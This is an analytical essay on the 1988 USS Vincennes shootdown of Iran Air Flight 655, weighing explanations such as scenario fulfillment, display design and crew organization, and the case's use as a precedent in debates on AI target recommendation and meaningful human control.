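# The USS Vincennes Shootdown of Iran Air 655 as a Precedent in Debates on AI Target Recommendation

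## Scenario fulfillment: when expectation shapes the evidence

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship belonged to an American task force in the Gulf and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, for Dubai. The crew took the climbing airliner, which did not answer their radio warnings, for an attacking F-14 fighter. Writers on military AI now cite the case for opposite conclusions: that people trust machines too much, that they trust them too little, and that a human decision-maker is no safeguard by himself.

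The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missile controls that tracks aircraft and can automate parts of an engagement. The crew followed the airliner from the combat information center, the room where a warship's sailors gather sensor data, identify contacts and advise the captain. One of them, the identification supervisor, checked aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Mode II codes are military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, but the supervisor attributed a Mode II code to it.

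The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing, but several of the crew remembered it descending. The Navy's investigators offered a psychological explanation for the conflict. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report, Rear Admiral William Fogarty gave the opinion that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. He used the term scenario fulfillment for the conduct of one man, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on aircraft to the ship's commanders over an internal voice circuit. Fogarty wrote that after a colleague announced that the contact was answering on Mode II, the military IFF mode, the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow" in an unconscious attempt to make the evidence fit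 a preconceived scenario.

Fogarty's claim is narrower than the one most people remember. He thought the coordinator and the identification supervisor had both become convinced that they were tracking an F-14, but he attributed the distortion only to the coordinator. He did not apply the term "scenario fulfillment" to Captain Will Rogers or to the crew as a whole.

Fogarty took the psychological explanation from a psychiatrist and a physiologist of the Navy Medical Corps, whom he had called in because the tapes and the testimony did not match. They reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. General George Crist, who endorsed the Fogarty report as head of U.S. Central Command, quoted their statement that scenario fulfillment could apply to this case, since a man with no doubt that he faces an F-14 "may reject incongruent data". Fogarty went further and reported that it appeared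 to apply.

Other accounts soon dropped these hedges. Before the Pentagon had finished its review, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the stress of combat had led to the misreadings. In October 1988 five psychologists told Congress, on behalf of the American Psychological Association, that predictable failings of judgment under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) traced this change and pointed out that the psychologists had worked from the Fogarty report and its endorsements. They were repeating its speculation without adding any observation of the crew. Congress then funded a research program on tactical decisions under stress, and papers from that program cited the Vincennes as their motivation.

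### What the term does and doesn't cover

Several neighboring ideas get mixed up with scenario fulfillment, and the case looks different depending on which one is meant.

The psychologist Gary Klein defines confirmation bias as looking for information that confirms a hypothesis when looking for disconfirming evidence would teach more. Collins quotes the passage in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*. A coordinator who checked the contact's speed but never its altitude would fit this definition. Fogarty instead charged that the coordinator had the altitude in front of him and reported the opposite of what it showed.

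In groupthink, members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement. The record contains a little evidence of this, since hardly anyone disputed the F-14 label. But one officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. A group can also misread a situation together without anyone hiding doubts.

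Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. The coordinator did the opposite on altitude when he contradicted the computer, which correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The Mode II report fits the definition better. The identification supervisor's readout did show a military code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and he attributed it to the airliner. He relied too heavily on that readout and did not use the ship's main track file, which held no such code for that contact.

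The remaining case is the ordinary one, in which the crew's prior belief is reasonable. A crew that expects trouble and gives that expectation only as much weight as the facts support has not distorted the evidence, but it may still shoot down an airliner. Much of the argument over the Vincennes is about whether the crew weighed its expectation reasonably and separately misreported the aircraft's altitude, or whether the expectation caused the misreport.

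### The argument, step by step

Scenario fulfillment explains the shootdown only if the crew expected an attack, the evidence about the aircraft was ambiguous or pointed away from an attack, the coordinator altered that evidence to fit the expectation, and the alteration led Rogers to fire.

Nobody seriously disputes that the crew expected an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual Iranian operation over the July 4 weekend. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military field from which the airliner took off, and the Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. But it is doubtful how much this expectation explains by itself, since the captain of the frigate USS Sides heard the same F-14 report and judged the aircraft no threat. Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, also acted less on expectation than the theory of scenario fulfillment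 would suggest. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that range because his ship had picked up no radar emissions from it.

Most of the evidence about the aircraft's identity was ambiguous. Military aircraft also use the Mode III code that the airliner was sending, an attacker might well fly down a commercial air corridor, and either a hostile pilot or a busy one might stay silent on the radio. The altitude reading was not open to interpretation, though the meaning of a climb is debatable. A console displayed the altitude as a number, and that number was rising.

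The hardest of the four points to establish is whether the coordinator altered the evidence to fit his expectation, and the first difficulty is timing.

The F-14 report spread through the combat information center about four minutes before Rogers turned the firing key. If the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 distorted the crew's readings, the errors should have started then. But according to the Fogarty report, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 20 seconds before he turned the key. At one point an operator radioed a warning to an "Iranian fighter" and accurately gave its altitude as 7,000 feet. A defender of scenario fulfillment can reply that the crew would expect an attacker to dive only in the last miles of its approach, when stress was also highest. That is fair, but it means that stress and proximity explain much of the error.

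The displays offer a rival explanation. The large screens that the commanders watched could not show altitude in real time. The consoles showed it as a bare figure, so that, as *["Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown]* puts the problem,

 a crewman had to remember earlier figures to know which way the aircraft was going. *"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007) is only a personal blog post, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had noticed the same gap in 1988. He asked the Navy to look at adding an "ascending" or "descending" indicator to the large screens, and to separate crucial information from the rest.

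Overload and a poor display explain how someone could miss a climb, but not why he would announce a descent. Expectation could explain the error. A later theory concerns track numbers, the labels that the computer gives contacts so that operators and ships can refer to the same object. It holds that the computer changed the airliner's number, and that crewmen who called up the old one got the altitude of a descending Navy A-6 attack jet. Fogarty raised a third possibility, that the coordinator had swapped range and altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Either mistake could have made the aircraft seem to be descending, because its range was falling the whole time.

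The figures fit fairly well with someone mistaking range for altitude. Crist describes the coordinator's reports as a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would get by hearing miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the altitude holding at about 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. This inference from remembered numbers does not prove that a mix-up happened, but a mix-up would not require an unconscious motive. At most, expectation would explain why nobody challenged the result.

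Roberts recounts that Rogers asked a Navy medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something the data did not support. The team answered that the same misperception in five or more people was "highly implausible". This was probably not the team that Fogarty had relied on, because he signed his report, with the medical opinion already in it, on 28 July, and the team Rogers questioned left on 7 August after three days with the crew. Roberts treats them as the same team, which would mean that Fogarty's own experts had disowned the diagnosis.

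The team's reasoning also assumes that five people saw a descent, when the record shows only that they remembered one. The operator who broadcast warnings on the military distress frequency recalled the aircraft starting down between 25 and 20 miles out. On the tape, the altitudes in his warnings rise from 4,000 feet to 7,000 to 9,000. Another man's figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. The five memories were formed after a shared disaster, by people who had heard one man shouting about a descent, so they are not independent readings. Crowe similarly wrote that the supporting witnesses had perhaps not reached their belief independently.

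The two endorsing officers disagreed about whether the descent reports caused the order to fire. Crist thought the last of these reports "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified contact much as he treated an F-14. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

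### Klein's objection

Klein comes at the diagnosis from a different direction. He works on naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, often with little time. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, presented a model in which such people recognize a situation as typical of a kind they know. Expectation, on this view, is part of what makes them good at the job. (The Navy's own interest in the field followed the shootdown, according to Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*.)

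In the passage that Collins reproduces, Klein says that the finding of distortion "does not feel right". People often explain away awkward facts, but trained operators are not supposed to change unambiguous numbers. One of the psychologists who appeared before Congress had compared the altitude error to a 1949 experiment in which people glimpsed playing cards printed in the wrong color and named them without noticing anything odd. He called this expectancy bias. The comparison is loose, since those subjects saw each card only briefly and the operators could look at their consoles again.

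Klein's main argument is that the charge of bias relies on hindsight. In the month before the shootdown, American forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 83 percent went to Iranian military aircraft and 1.3 percent (two) to commercial aircraft. If Rogers had held his fire and an F-14 had hit his ship, critics would have accused him of ignoring the base rate. Klein argues that bias "explains too much" to be a real explanation, because it could account for either outcome.

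Klein's argument answers well the loose version of the charge, that the decision to fire was biased because the crew expected an attack. It is much weaker against the strict version, that expectation led the crew to misread the evidence. The crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending, an error that would not have occurred in Klein's imagined attack and that needs an explanation whatever the outcome.

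The base rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Collins doubts that challenged aircraft are the right group to count, with good reason, because ships challenged the aircraft they already found suspicious, while more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the region. Military aircraft were also not necessarily attacking. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was on 2 February, so none of the roughly 125 Iranian military aircraft challenged in the month counted made a confirmed attack on a ship. The gun battle on 3 July raised the odds of an attack, though nobody can say by how much.

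### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference between a strong expectation and corrupted evidence. Suppose the crew gives a contact a 30% chance of being hostile, or odds of 3 to 7, and an airliner is ten times as likely as an attacker to be climbing. If the crew correctly reads a climb, the odds of hostility fall to 3 to 70, a chance of about 4%. If someone instead reports the climb as a descent, and an attacker is ten times as likely as an airliner to be descending, the odds rise to 30 to 7, or about 81%.

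The table repeats the calculation for a more fearful crew, and for a case in which altitude says little about intent.

| Starting chance of hostility | Strength of the altitude evidence | Climb read correctly | Climb misreported as descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 to 1 | 4% | 81% |
| 80% | 10 to 1 | 29% | 98% |
| 30% | 1.5 to 1 | 22% | 39% |
| 80% | 1.5 to 1 | 73% | 86% |

With strong altitude evidence, even a crew that starts out 80% sure the aircraft is hostile drops to 29% if it reads the climb correctly. It would have had to start at about 98% to end at 81% after a correct reading. Here the misreport contributes far more to the error than the fear does. In the strict sense of the term, scenario fulfillment counts the expectation twice, once in the crew's starting estimate and again when it leads the crew to read the climb as a descent.

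The lower rows are closer to Crowe's view. If an attacker might plausibly be climbing too, a frightened crew stays frightened whatever the console shows, and correcting the altitude report lowers its estimate of the probability of an attack only from 86% to 73%. Crist and Crowe disagree largely about which rows resemble the real case, and the investigation produced no figure that would settle the question.

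### Does an aid share its users' expectations?

Scenario fulfillment can support opposite arguments about AI decision-support systems. One is that software that recommends or rejects targets acts as a check, because it is not influenced by the holiday warnings or the stress of being under fire. Fogarty's opinion gives this some support. He thought Rogers might not have engaged if the ship's computer had been his only source of tactical information. The opposing argument is that a recommendation has the same effect as the Mode II report, because it arrives early and gives everyone an explanation that shapes how they interpret later information.

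The hopeful argument depends on the system's errors being independent of its users' errors. A system that feels no fear can still absorb its users' assumptions through its rules, its training data or the labels that operators enter. On the Vincennes, under standing guidance, operators labeled tracks coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy" before anyone knew more about them. A recommender built on such entries would take the crew's suspicion as input and return it as a result.

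The argument for concern assumes that the system's output depends on evidence its users have already counted, and that they fail to see this. Take another invented case, a system that flags 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If it works from its own evidence, a flag should raise a 30% suspicion that a contact is hostile to about 79%. If it repeats the operator's F-14 label, which the crew has already counted, the flag should leave the suspicion at 30%. A crew that cannot tell these situations apart will raise its suspicion to 79% in the second case without new evidence. The concern is much weaker where the system has separate evidence, although people can still follow a wrong flag.

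The altitude in Aegis came from radar and did not depend on what the crew believed. The F-14 tag recorded the crew's belief, which an operator had typed in. The large screens in front of Rogers could display the tag but not the altitude.

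## The captain's reliance on the combat information center

Captain Will Rogers faced those large screens and had his own console readout, which could have given him the airliner's altitude if he had selected that contact. He had selected the Iranian gunboats instead. General Crist wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation that Rogers kept his screen on the boats because he thought they were the more immediate danger. Rogers did not normally use the readout, because he considered his operators better trained to read it.

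Nearly everything Rogers knew about the aircraft came from people talking to him. Some of it came over an internal voice circuit reserved for the captain and his senior coordinators. On 3 July other operators had joined the circuit, the crew had to switch between it and a second one as the quality dropped, and Fogarty found that it was hard to get information across. The rest came from the officer on Rogers's left, his main adviser on air warfare, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. Lustig had served aboard for five years, and his job was to reduce the air picture to a recommendation.

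A report from one petty officer could thus reach Rogers twice, first over the circuit and then from Lustig as an assessment, and sound like two reports. Lustig did not check the report before passing it on. Crist pointed out that a quick look at the readout in front of Lustig would have shown the altitude increasing. Lustig explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He was also handling the radio reports to headquarters on both the sea and air battles, and Fogarty thought this made it harder for him to assess the contact independently.

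Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. In his first report to Rogers, Lustig said that an F-14 was closing on the ship and ignoring challenges. An officer warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft between two and three minutes before the missiles were launched. He had been watching its altitude rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, but nobody seems to have asked him why he thought so.

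Rogers refused Lustig's request to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away because of the lack of radar emissions. Waiting until it was about 10 miles away gave him roughly another minute and a half. The reports that it was descending, whatever their source, arrived during that time.

### His reasons for firing

Rogers later gave Fogarty's team sixteen indicators he had used to declare the aircraft hostile, one of which is blank in the published report. The table marks whether each of the other fifteen was true, not whether it was a good reason to fire. These judgments are based on Fogarty's findings, with one addition from *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office.

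| What Rogers cited | Verdict | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas | True | The task force had told the ship about the move |
| Iranian fighters had flown during the naval battle of 18 April | True | F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas that day |
| The aircraft did not answer warnings | True | The pilot was probably not monitoring the civil distress frequency |
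| Intelligence warned of a greater threat over the July 4 weekend | True | The warning was general |
| Intelligence predicted hostile activity after an Iraqi victory | True | The ship's warning was of Revolutionary Guard attacks on shipping |
| The aircraft was off the centerline that airliners usually followed | True | It was 3.37 miles off the centerline of a corridor 20 miles wide |
| It was lower than airliners usually flew | Uncertain | The last altitudes he heard were wrong, and the comparison depends on the ship's own past observations |
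| Its speed was increasing | True | It sped up gradually to about 385 knots, though some of the crew remembered 445 |
| Its altitude was decreasing | False | It climbed until the missiles hit |
| It was on a steady closing course | True | The Vincennes was about a mile from the corridor's centerline |
| It was sending a Mode II military code | False | It sent only Mode III |
| It gave off no radar emissions, which is possible for an F-14 | True | No American ship detected the Airbus's weather radar either |
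| F-14s could attack ships | Uncertain | The Navy thought Iran might have modified them, but Cox writes that there was no actual intelligence of air-to-surface missiles |
| It appeared to be maneuvering to attack | False | It flew a normal climb inside its corridor |
| Nobody could identify it by sight | True | No American fighters were on patrol there to look |

Ten of the fifteen were true, but most of those ten were just as compatible with an airliner. Flight 655 was closing on the Vincennes because the ship had maneuvered almost underneath the airliner's route. The intelligence warnings were about the week in general, not about this particular aircraft. Even the distance from the centerline looked worse than it was, because Lustig's screen showed the corridor as a single line without its width.

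The three false items were the military code, the descent and the attack maneuver. They would have best distinguished an F-14 from an Airbus, and each depended on someone's reading or interpretation of the data.

### Was the reliance reasonable?

Admiral Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that a captain has to rely on his team, since nobody can double-check every piece of data during a battle. He also argued that none of the team's mistakes had been critical, including those about the F-14 label, the Mode II report and the altitude. Without the Mode II report, Rogers would still have known that an attacker might send a civilian code or none at all, as Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April.

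Crowe focused on the facts that Rogers couldn't control or dismiss. Rogers was fighting gunboats when an aircraft from a military airfield flew straight at him without answering, and he had very little time. Crowe thought Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft and the gunboats were connected until somebody proved otherwise, and "the proof never came." In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of a "sense of inexorability" in the evidence.

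Crowe's claim that the errors weren't critical is too broad. If a civilian code, a climb and a position inside an air corridor would not have changed the decision, it is hard to see how an airliner could have survived except by answering the radio or turning away. Iran had ten civilian flights scheduled out of Bandar Abbas that day. Fogarty even listed the possibility of a suicide attack among the grounds for the decision, and no transponder code could rule that out. Rogers himself acted as though more information could be useful, since he waited for it at 20 miles.

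The argument from necessity is much better, since a captain who tried to verify everything would have no attention left for the gunboats. But the altitude was only one number to check, and Crowe himself wrote that Lustig or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm a report that changes the situation just before the captain fires. Crist had issued Lustig a letter of censure for failing to do this. Crowe recommended dropping it, partly because publicity had defeated the purpose of a private letter, and Carlucci withdrew it. Rogers had trusted Lustig, who had trusted the petty officers, and the Navy disciplined nobody for the false report.

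A commander can also be held responsible for how his information is produced. Rogers had reorganized the watch for the Gulf by placing Lustig, his best air-warfare officer, beside him. An inexperienced officer who had not completed his formal qualification became the anti-air warfare coordinator, who normally supervised the operators and checked their reports. Fogarty found that the new arrangement left the coordinator acting largely as a console operator. He also thought that the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who reported the descent, had taken a leading role because he saw weakness above him.

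Crist accepted that the change had removed a double check but still called it a sound tactical decision, because training and drills had given Rogers no reason to foresee the problem. That is a fair defense against a charge of negligence, but it does not address the complaint that the captain's own arrangement made the bad report more likely to reach him unchallenged.

Cox reports that commanders of other ships on the scene thought Rogers had got into "a jam of his own making" by acting too aggressively toward the gunboats. If they were right, the shortage of time excuses him less, because he had helped to create it. Rogers had accepted responsibility. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted his message to his superiors the day after the shootdown: "I and I alone am fully responsible." Crowe could agree with that and still find no culpable conduct, because a commander can be answerable for a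 disaster without having acted unreasonably on what he was told.

### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft without an Aegis system. Cox writes that its captain, Commander David Carlson, ordered radio warnings and then pointed the ship's missile radar at the aircraft, since a military pilot with a warning receiver would probably react. The aircraft kept climbing steadily and gave off no emissions typical of an F-14, and Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not transmit this conclusion because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis radar than he did.

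On this account, Carlson set aside his own correct reading because of what he believed another ship's equipment could do. This differs from ordinary automation bias because he had no particular output to follow. That equipment, the Aegis system, was known for detecting and tracking aircraft, which it did very well, but Crowe wrote that it "was never advertised" as able to identify their type. The Vincennes crew, not Aegis, labeled the plane an F-14. The Aegis data matched Carlson's reading of the altitude, which was the evidence that mattered most to him.

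Carlson gave his own account in the September 1989 issue of the naval magazine *Proceedings*. According to Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989), he wrote that his radar had shown the airliner climbing in a nonthreatening way inside the commercial corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quoted his impression, after a month of watching the Vincennes, that restraint "was not her long suit". The article supports Cox's account of what Carlson saw but fits less well with Carlson's deference, because an officer who already thought the cruiser too aggressive had a strong reason to speak up. Perhaps he trusted the crew's radar despite distrusting their temperament.

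The investigation's timeline complicates this account. It records that Carlson judged the contact a "non-threat", partly because of how close it would come to his own ship and partly because of an F-14's capability against ships. This suggests he thought the aircraft might be a harmless F-14, rather than that he had identified it as an airliner. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* (1993), David Evans likewise wrote that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft, and that Carlson learned only minutes afterwards that his own specialists had identified its commercial transponder code.

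The Sides had trouble with its internal reporting too. One of its operators had judged the aircraft to be a Haj flight, as crews called the regular service to the Emirates, and a second man recalled that the two of them had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Carlson may also have stayed silent for other reasons. The task force's surface commander had just put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control, and Carlson had turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

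Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, is a better-documented example of an outsider deferring to Aegis. He agreed to Rogers's plan to engage the aircraft and told him to warn it first. Fogarty listed confidence in Rogers and in "the capability of the AEGIS system" among Less's reasons for agreeing. Less had no usable live data link, so he could not have verified the report himself.

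### Approval and judgment

Rogers turned the firing key, so formally a human decided. But he acted on a recommendation whose basis he had little time to check. Even under a rule that a human must approve each attack, someone in that position can give approval without adding any judgment of his own. This argument matters more as AI moves into earlier stages of targeting. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, describes an early focus on weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, and an apparently growing use of AI in the decisions around targeting.

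Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, made the fullest use of the Vincennes as a precedent. They cataloged 28 air defense systems and examined failures involving four systems, asking whether people had "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners want in a treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that operators need to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and be able to scrutinize the system's decisions. They conclude that operators often formally keep the final decision, but that it is "in practice often meaningless".

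The Vincennes supports that conclusion less well than Bode and Watts's other cases do. They acknowledge that Aegis reportedly performed as designed, and they attribute the disaster to the complexity of human-machine interaction. Their stronger evidence comes from the Patriot missile system, whose operators in automatic mode have only seconds to veto an attack. They also make two mistakes about the Vincennes. They write that the instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, which contradicts their earlier account. And they put four minutes between its detection and the decision to fire, rather than Fogarty's roughly seven, which makes Rogers's situation seem closer to a Patriot operator's than it was.

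Rogers also did more than approve, since he turned down Lustig's request at 20 miles and had a reason for it. He could have selected the contact and read its altitude in a few seconds, but he had no reason to doubt the altitude report in particular. The argument fits Admiral Less better, since he had only the ship's word to go on. The narrower lesson from Rogers is that a person can exercise real judgment and still be wrong if the facts he weighs come from the same people who are recommending the attack.

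The analogy has a more basic problem, which is that Rogers could question the people advising him. If he had asked how anyone knew the aircraft was an F-14, an honest answer would have been that an operator had seen a military code early in the flight and that it had not reappeared. A commander can't ask that of software that gives a score without its reasons. People can also reveal unintentionally that their reports may be unreliable. Crist thought the shouting in the reports should have made Lustig check them, but a program's wrong output may look exactly like a right one.

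Being able to ask questions helped Rogers less than one might expect. According to Cox, who accepts the track-number theory, Rogers did ask for an update and received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. If he had asked Lustig, he would probably have heard the petty officer's belief again. The case also differs from AI target recommendation because people on the Vincennes made the recommendation, while the evidence against it was in the machine. If software makes the recommendation, the person approving it needs evidence from a source other than that software.

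Writers who agree that human control can exist in name only disagree about the remedy. Bode and Watts want international law to require the conditions that make control real. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that such control is sometimes impossible, or an illusion that distracts from other ways of making AI safer, and cites ship self-defense systems that respond at superhuman speed. The Vincennes is a poor example of that problem, because Rogers had minutes to decide and the correct altitude was available on the consoles around him.

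## Was it a failure of automation, crew or organization?

The claim that automation failed on 3 July 1988 can mean that the software malfunctioned, that it worked as specified but its design misled the crew, or that its presence in the Gulf changed how people behaved. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

When most people say software failed, they mean it malfunctioned. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, gives a clear example. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Army investigators blamed a timing error that made the computer lose precision when it ran for long periods.

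No investigator reported anything comparable in Aegis. Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation that the system "performed as designed" and that its data were accurate. The Navy had an interest in that conclusion. Time reported a suspicion in Washington that someone had leaked the finding of human error to protect Aegis, on which 14 carrier battle groups depended. The specialists who analyzed the ship's tapes for Fogarty also included people from the Aegis program office. But Fogarty had data from USS Sides and separate intelligence that also showed the aircraft climbing, so the evidence for the recorded altitude doesn't come only from the program office.

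The case that the design misled the crew is much stronger. The displays made a climb easy to miss, and the equipment that read transponder codes could pick up a reply from the wrong aircraft. To query an aircraft, the operator set a range gate, the band of distances from which the readout would accept replies. The gate did not move with the aircraft. Crowe wrote that the identification supervisor had set his over Bandar Abbas and might have picked up another aircraft's military code. He could have been misled this way without any equipment malfunctioning.

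There is some evidence that Aegis changed behavior, but mostly among people who weren't operating it. Carlson assumed that the cruiser had more information than he did, and Admiral Less trusted the system when he approved the engagement. The Navy had also sent the ship into the Gulf because it carried Aegis. Crowe defended that choice, arguing that no American ship was better at stopping Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could strike within seconds of launch. He conceded that the system's great advantage, detecting targets far enough away to give its operators time, can be much smaller near an airfield.

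### Crew error under stress

Fogarty's finding of crew error rests on the best evidence in the case, because his team could compare what people remembered with second-by-second recordings of what the consoles displayed and which buttons the operators pressed. The crew was working under difficult conditions. It was their first combat, and *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) describes loose books and equipment flying around the combat information center as the ship heeled in a hard turn.

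Rochlin, a Berkeley scholar of large technical organizations, accepts that stress contributed but calls it "in no way explanatory". His objection is a good one because warships fight under stress, so a display or watch team that works only in calm conditions was inadequate before the engagement began. Calling the descent report a stress error also does not explain why the error took that form or why nobody caught it.

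*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reached a similar view by a different method. Dotterway used regression and correlation to compare the altitudes that witnesses remembered with the recorded ones. She concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought, and that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart because they lacked negative feedback, meaning information that would have exposed the mistake and let them correct it. Her findings support Rogers's account of a confused track number. However, they do not independently confirm his views or those of Nancy Roberts, because Dotterway interviewed Rogers for the thesis and Roberts supervised it.

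According to the Los Angeles Times, Defense Secretary Carlucci responded to the shootdown by announcing psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the devices that displayed information about approaching targets. He would have had little reason to change the displays if he had thought the operators were the whole problem.

### Design and procurement

Ding goes back to the development of Aegis by the electronics company RCA, which won the main contract in 1969 and did the work at Moorestown, New Jersey. RCA followed a waterfall process, in which developers write down the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system in that order. Operators give feedback only near the end. By then, Ding argues, confusing displays are too expensive to fix, and nobody has had much chance to learn how operators will use the system.

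Ding's best witness is Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. Jaffe wanted the display to include a rate-of-change indicator for altitude, which would have shown whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he was "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He also recalled that RCA sent the Navy its software requirements and that the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours. Ding adds that the military software standard of the time restricted designers and users from revising the specifications together. If Jaffe remembers correctly, he had foreseen the weakness that Crowe noticed after the shootdown killed 290 people.

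The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, also questioned how the Navy tested Aegis. Its report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the interviews it relied on had ended in March 1988, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped its findings. The auditors criticized the test site at Moorestown because it was on land, couldn't fire missiles, and tested different versions of the system from those in service. They also found that threats on the test ranges came only from a predictable area, and that crews could tell a test was about to begin when aircraft left the area. Newsweek later reported that the Navy feared Congress would stop funding Aegis if the trials went badly.

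Richard Pew, one of the psychologists who testified to Congress, argued more generally that designers decide what to automate while defining a system's basic architecture, and that they needed better ways to study human operators at that stage.

Ding's argument is weakest where it links this process to the missile launch. In 2023, Jaffe was recalling a dispute from the 1970s, long after the shootdown had made his proposal look prescient. Ding reports in an endnote that Jaffe thought some of his managers' objections were valid: the screen had little room, more data could overload the operators, and the vertical width of the radar beam could confuse the calculation. An arrow that flickered between up and down might have been worse than no arrow. Jaffe's supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator, but this somewhat supports Ding's argument, because Jaffe blamed the omission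 on senior officers who had never used such systems in operations.

In Ding's account, the auditors criticized the realism of the tests, not the altitude display. His claim that nobody could have fixed the flaws once operators had found them is hard to reconcile with Carlucci's announcement that the Navy would modify the displays. Presumably the deaths made the Navy willing to pay for changes it would not have funded before.

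Ding's choice of cases cannot settle the matter either. He examines three sets of accidents involving systems built by the waterfall process, with little early feedback from users, and one success, the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers got a lot of early feedback. To show that the waterfall process raises the risk of accidents, he would also need to look at waterfall systems that had none. He counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. The omission is striking, but it is evidence of where the investigators looked, and the cause could still have been there.

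### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow described systems that are both complex, with parts that interact in ways their operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled, so that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. He thought such systems would have accidents however carefully people ran them, because they need central control to respond quickly but local judgment to handle surprises, and these needs conflict.

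If the track-number theory is right, it fits this description well, because each step in the confusion was routine and the harm came from the combination. Ding replies that this was predictable, and that the software should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number. Roberts told him the risk was well known.

Rochlin distinguishes control from management. An organization can control events only if it has correct information and a model that covers every situation it will meet, so that it can compare events with the model's predictions and correct any difference. People who manage events accept that their model is incomplete and adjust as they go, like an outfielder tracking a fly ball. Rochlin worried that military commanders were using computers to extend control into situations that people can only manage. When the model is wrong, tight links between units spread the error.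 The mistaken F-14 label on the Vincennes is a fair example, since it soon reached the key people on the ship and headquarters in Bahrain.

Rochlin also points to the Sides, where a crew with less advanced technology judged the same aircraft correctly "in precisely the same circumstances". But the circumstances differed, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. According to David Evans's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a data link gave Carlson virtually the same information that Rogers saw on his large screens. If so, the difference in technology explains less than Rochlin thinks.

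More generally, Perrow's theory cannot predict which accident will happen, or when. It also applies only if the system had no slack, but Rogers had enough to hold his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Ding overstates the time pressure by repeating Bode and Watts's mistaken figure of four minutes.

### High reliability and the crew's experience

Other researchers doubt that accidents of this kind are inevitable. They have studied organizations that run dangerous technology with very few disasters, including the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. They credit habits such as deferring to experienced operators, learning from failures and letting people on the spot depart from procedure when necessary. The Vincennes did badly by these standards. An inexperienced officer supervised the air-warfare operators, a petty officer compensated by shouting, and nobody followed up the warning about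 a commercial aircraft. Newsweek, quoted by Ding, reported that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

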